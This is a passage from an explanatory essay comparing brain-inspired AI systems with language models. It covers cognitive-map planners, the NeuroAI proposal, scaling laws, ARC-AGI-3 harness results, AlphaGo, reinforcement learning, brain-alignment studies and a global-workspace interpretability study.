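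*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's contest, records that her paper won first prize for papers. The model still has its predecessor's main limitation. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that it solved nothing when the researchers replaced a puzzle's identification number with a blank or random one. Voting across 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle accounted for almost 11 points of its score. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that having few weights doesn't make the calculation proportionally small, because the network uses the same weights repeatedly and voting multiplies the number of runs.

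### Planning with a map

Researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria have taken ideas from a different part of the brain, the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation. Rats and people seem to form "cognitive maps" there, and people use similar maps for abstract ideas as well as places.

Stöckl, Yang and Maass (2024), in *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan*, showed how a map could make planning simple. Their program gives every situation a position, s, and every action an arrow, v, and learns to satisfy this rule:

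next position ≈ s + v

After each action it compares the position it predicted with the one it reached, and adjusts both the positions and the arrows to reduce the error. It needs no backpropagation through layers. To plan, it scores each available action by how well its arrow points towards the goal:

score = (goal position − s) · v

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, as in attention. If the goal is 3 units east and 1 unit north, or (3, 1), a step east, (1, 0), scores 3 and a step north, (0, 1), scores 1. The program steps east and recalculates the scores. If the goal moves, the program can use the same map immediately.

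Real problems rarely fit on a flat map, so the program uses a space with up to a few thousand dimensions. Random arrows in such a space are nearly at right angles to each other, so an action that leads nowhere useful usually scores close to zero. On abstract networks of linked points, the program found routes almost as short as those of Dijkstra's algorithm and A*, two standard methods that plan the whole route in advance. Stöckl and colleagues could explain this with geometry alone. But they supplied the list of possible situations and actions, and assumed that something outside the program would indicate which actions were available.

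Hui Lin, Yukun Yang, Wolfgang Maass and two others describe a newer planner from the same laboratory in *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). According to Graz University of Technology (2026), the planner borrows three mechanisms from the brain. It has a cognitive map, uses randomness to simulate possible next steps, and breaks information and plans into reusable parts. If a simulated step leads towards the goal, the planner follows it and simulates more steps from there.

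The team tested the planner on navigating a flat space, navigating an abstract space with many dimensions, and putting together or taking apart a silhouette made of building blocks. The university reports that the planner succeeded at all three, could adapt to changed situations without retraining, and uses much less energy than large networks, but its announcement gives no success rates or energy measurements. The Brighter Side of News' *Brain-inspired AI model adapts and plans without massive data centers* points out that the 20 watts often mentioned alongside the planner is the brain's power consumption.

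Maass and his colleagues don't claim to have built general AI. They say the work is at an early stage and isn't meant to compete with large language models. They hope it will be useful in robots, vehicles and other devices that have to plan with little power. That is a sensible aim for a planner that works once it has a suitable map, but a general reasoner would also have to work out which situations and actions to put on the map.

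### The case for more neuroscience

Anthony Zador thinks AI researchers have barely begun to use what neuroscience can offer. In 2023 he and more than 20 others, including Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and James DiCarlo, published a proposal called *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI*. They argued that AI still lacks abilities animals have, such as controlling a body in an unpredictable world, adapting quickly to new conditions, and doing both with very little energy.

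"Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI" proposes an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match the skills of a real one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers would start with simple species and move on to more complex ones. The paper also calls for shared simulators, more basic research on neural circuits, and training for scientists in both neuroscience and AI.

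Their argument is based on evolution. Perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while human language appeared only recently. They infer that reasoning is built on the older abilities of perception and movement, and that a machine with the abilities of a mouse might be most of the way to having those of a person.

One objection to this approach is that brain-inspired systems have so far succeeded only at narrow tasks. The Recursive Cortical Network read distorted letters, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model needed new training for each set of puzzles, and the Graz planner has three demonstrations. Other researchers have carefully examined the components of only one of these systems, and they found that its most brain-like features contributed little or made it worse.

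Zador and his co-authors could fairly answer that these projects were tiny. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained her ARC model in about three days on four graphics processors, and nobody has tried most brain-inspired designs at close to the scale of a leading language model. Convolutional networks also looked like a narrow tool before AlexNet, but banks already relied on them, while the reasoning systems have had no comparable practical success.

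The order in which AI abilities developed is also a problem for their argument from evolution. If reasoning depended on the skills of a mouse, engineers would have had to build something like a mouse first. But language models learned to write essays and solve mathematical problems without a body, mostly by imitating what people had written.

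## Imitating what people write: language models

Language models imitate one kind of human behaviour, writing, and the largest have learned from trillions of words. They are the biggest test so far of whether imitation can produce general capabilities.

### Predicting the next word

Developers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network is a transformer, built around the attention step that vision transformers later borrowed. It reads the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For a text of T tokens:

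loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

Backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. The text contains the right answer for every position, so nobody has to label anything. Developers call this stage pre-training.

Suppose the text says "Seventeen plus twenty-five is forty-two". A network that has learned only that a number comes next might spread its probability evenly over 100 numbers, giving "forty-two" a probability of 0.01 and a loss of −log 0.01 = 4.6. A network that can add might give it 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. Memorising sums would also reduce the loss, but there are a trillion ways to pair two numbers below a million. A method for adding takes up far less room than a table of sums, which is all the calculators in Yudkowsky's parable had.

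Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's builders, uses the example of a detective novel to make the same point. Near the end, the detective gathers the suspects and announces the murderer's name. A network would have to follow the clues to predict that name well.

These examples show what would lower the loss, but training might not find it. Adam Karvonen tested this with chess in 2024. He trained a small language model on games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. He could then read the position of the pieces and an estimate of the players' skill from the network's activity. When he altered the network's internal representation of the board, its moves changed to fit the new position. So training had produced a model of the board, and the network was using it to choose moves.

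### What the developers specify

Developers choose the network's design, the data and the loss. They can also forecast how far the loss will fall. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to several hundred training runs:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss is 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.94. Doubling the amount of text would lower it to about 1.91. But the formula doesn't predict whether the network will learn to add or play chess, or how it will do so.

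In this sense language models are a case of blind imitation. Their builders carefully test which data to use, but they don't know in advance which features of human writing a network will learn to reason from. Unlike the people who simulate worms and flies, they don't try to copy the mechanism behind the behaviour.

### How general the results are

In February 2026 Google reported that its Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved 77 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of grid puzzles on which the Hierarchical Reasoning Model had solved 2 per cent. ARC-AGI-3, from the organisation that made ARC-AGI-2, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all the games.

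ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two very different scores for the model that OpenAI released in September 2026. They come from two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the game. With the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The percentages below come from games that aren't public:

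| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the second harness with no reasoning effort than in the first at maximum effort. It also corrects a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score came from the Standard harness. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect of memory on Sol.

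The Standard score, 62.7 per cent, is better for comparing companies' models, because every model gets the same harness. The higher score also seems fair for judging what Astra can do, since a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player among them on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. It still doesn't call Astra a general AI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life.

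Astra also did well in a very different field, mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of hard problems, and its top level, Tier 4, consists of research-level ones. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98 per cent on Tier 4. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent on an earlier version of the set.

A single system that learns unfamiliar games and solves research problems in mathematics is far more general than any system built from a wiring diagram or a theory of the cortex. But OpenAI attributes these scores to a combination of pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work, so they don't show how much came from imitation.

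### Imitation in Go

The two stages are easier to separate in the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo started with a network trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. The network learned to predict the move the player had made, much as a language model predicts the next word, and it was right 57 per cent of the time. DeepMind then improved a copy by reinforcement learning. The copy played games and was trained to make the winner's moves more likely. It beat the original, which only imitated people, in more than 80 per cent of games.

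AlphaGo combined its networks with a search through possible continuations, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. The search worked better with the network that imitated human moves than with the stronger copy. DeepMind attributed this to people considering a wider range of promising moves, which gives the search more moves to explore.

AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used no human games. DeepMind gave it the rules, and it began by playing at random. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted human moves better and was the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero was playing better than it within a day.

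Human games therefore helped AlphaGo get started without limiting how well it could play, and they proved unnecessary. Go suits this method unusually well, though, because a short program can contain all the rules, a computer can play millions of games, and the winner is always clear. Nobody can write a similar program to judge legal advice or a novel.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Language models go through a similar sequence. After pre-training, developers usually train them on examples of good answers, which is more imitation. Then comes reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers, or code that has to pass tests. In a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer gets a score:

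advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely. If all eight are wrong, no answer is better than the average and the model learns nothing from them.

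Imitation has to come first because a network that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular 20-token answer once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts on average. AlphaGo Zero did not have this problem because one side wins even when both play at random.

In 2025 DeepSeek described a model called R1-Zero, which went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, without a stage in between to train it on examples of good reasoning. During reinforcement learning, its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and it began to write longer answers and check its own work. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which its name recalls, it had already been trained on a vast amount of human text, which probably included many worked solutions.

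Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested it in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem in one try has a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent tries. Yue's group found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when each had only a few tries, but the original models solved more when given enough tries. The training seemed to make the models favour methods they already had and lose some of the rarer ones.

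Later work found that the result depends on how the model is trained. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia ran reinforcement learning for much longer and on more varied tasks, and their model solved some problems that the original failed to solve however many attempts it was given. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue then trained small models on invented problems, so they knew exactly what each stage of training contained. Reinforcement learning produced new abilities only on problems slightly beyond what pre-training had covered. It could extend a skill to an unfamiliar setting if pre-training had included at least a few examples of that setting. Imitation therefore limits these models, but further training can extend what they can do.

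Tools extend what a model can do. In another test by ARC Prize, Astra could write and run its own code while it played. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize attributes that performance to the model and its tools together.

### Language models and brain recordings

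Neuroscientists have compared language models with the brain much as they compared image networks with the visual cortex. They record brain activity while people read or listen to sentences or stories, then try to predict it from the model's internal activity on the same text. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models. The best model predicted nearly all the explainable variation in some of the recordings, and models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better. The result encouraged the idea that the brain, too, understands language by predicting it.

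Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined the same recordings in 2024 and found simpler explanations for much of the match. For some of the data, researchers had split the recordings at random into training and test sets, so neighbouring moments ended up in both. With that split, a model based only on the fact that brain activity changes slowly predicted the activity better than the language model did. Much the same mistake had spoiled the experiment on recognising objects from EEG.

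The match between language models and the brain seems to be real. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found it in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But the study also tested surprisal, the loss on a single word, and the pattern of surprisal across the model's layers differed from the pattern of the match with the brain. This counts against prediction as the main reason for the match. Brains and language models may match because both respond to what words mean.

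In *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026), which covers both speaking and listening, the match with brain activity peaked in the middle layers of all three models tested. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) argues that researchers should call a match "alignment" only if it passes stricter tests. The match should survive controls, depend on a specific mechanism, and reproduce the pattern of similarity between one person's brain and another's.

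Models trained directly on people's choices can similarly learn what people tend to do without always taking account of what the task requires. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model trained further on about 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' own models in almost every experiment. Researchers at Zhejiang University then changed the instructions so that the right response was always the same letter, but Centaur often still chose what people had chosen in the original task.

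### A structure like a global workspace

A more surprising likeness is inside the models. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later worked out how neurons might implement it. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. The workspace holds very little, so pieces of information compete to enter. The activity of the one that gets in suddenly grows and spreads, which is called ignition. People can report what is in the workspace and reason with it, but they don't need the workspace to keep their balance or parse sentences.

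In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported something similar in its Claude models, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They began by looking for what a model is ready to say. At each layer, a transformer holds a list of numbers, h, for each token. They used backpropagation to calculate how a small change in h would affect what the model writes, now or later, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts to get a table, J. Leaving out a rescaling step, their "Jacobian lens" is:

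word scores = softmax(W × J × h)

W is the table the model uses to turn its final layer into words. Averaging over many texts picks out ideas the model could put into words when relevant, not just its next word.

When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Each word has its own direction in h. If h contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", swapping them gives 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The researchers made this kind of swap, leaving the rest of h unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of 50 such questions with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

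They then tested whether the rest of the activity could do the same job. For 90 questions, they found the pattern that represented the hidden step and split it into the part the lens could read and the remainder. The readable part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern's variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of cases, and in only 6 per cent when they stopped the change from spreading into the readable part.

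The model also did many things without this apparent workspace. While Claude was reading a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. Claude then named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When they suppressed the strongest contents of the workspace, the model could still classify texts and find facts in them, but it failed nearly all questions that required two steps of reasoning.

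Nobody had designed this structure. Gurnee and colleagues also found it in a model that had only been pre-trained, so predicting text was enough to produce it. Later training added the point of view of the assistant that Claude plays. When the researchers told the models not to think about something, words such as "damn" or "failure" appeared inside the fully trained model on more than 80 per cent of trials, compared with at most 30 per cent for the pre-trained one.

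Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark and suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible thinking. They also note differences from the brain. Loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, while signals in a transformer pass through the layers once for each token. The lens finds about 25 active words at a time, though many belong to the same idea, while human working memory holds three or four items. Ignition still needs a fuller demonstration, although later tests showed the model switching sharply between two readings of an ambiguous input.

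Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI could be conscious, accept that some of the model's representations are especially available for reasoning and report. They are less sure that these form one connected workspace, because the lens may pick out any directions that strongly influence later words, even if those directions have little else in common. No one has shown that the model contains separate processors for a workspace to connect, either. Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind on the inner workings of language models, reproduced the main results in an openly available model, Qwen 3.6. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory, but declined to judge how closely it resembles the brain's.

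Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. For someone who wants to copy the brain, it matters more that a feature of human thought may have appeared in Claude without anyone copying it. There are at least two possible reasons. Any system that reasons in steps may need this kind of workspace, or human text may carry traces of the workspace in its writers' heads. Studying a model that learned to reason without human text could help distinguish these explanations.

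### Objections to this route

Yann LeCun, whose group built the early digit readers, thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence because text contains too little of the world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. He wants machines to learn from video by making abstract predictions of what will happen, without filling in every detail. One reply is that most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth develop ordinary intelligence. His argument is stronger for robots, which need physical skills that people rarely write down.

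LeCun has also argued that errors build up as a model writes. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the answer, a 1,000-token answer has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of being right, or about 1 in 23,000. This assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Models trained by reinforcement learning often go back and correct errors, and they now solve problems that take many thousands of tokens, so the objection is much weaker now.

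Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", objects to imitation itself. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. In his view, they have no goal in the world, so they have no measure of whether they acted well. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, as AlphaGo Zero overtook programs that had learned from human games.

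Andrej Karpathy replied that animals don't start from nothing either. He called pre-training "our crappy evolution", a practical substitute for what animals inherit. Zador makes a similar point about the colt that walks within hours of birth. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also gives a model a goal of sorts. But Sutton is right that most models stop learning once they are released. Dehaene and Naccache likewise observe that a conversation leaves a model's long-term connections unchanged. Astra's results show that a model can learn a new game within a single session, but its weights are the same afterwards.

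The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models depend too heavily on resemblance to their training data and don't build reliable models of the world. He often cites chess, where large language models that can recite the rules have made illegal moves. He wants to combine networks with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules. Karvonen's chess network is evidence that training on text can produce a model of the world, at least in a small, well-defined domain. It doesn't show that a language model trained on text about every subject will model each of them equally well.

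ARC Prize found that Astra, in its notes on the ARC games, had invented a compact notation for each game, with symbols for objects, rules and plans. One note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which records changes to two of the game's mechanisms. Marcus could say that the model succeeded by using symbols, as he had recommended. But he had expected that engineers would have to build the symbols in, and a trained network invented this notation by itself.
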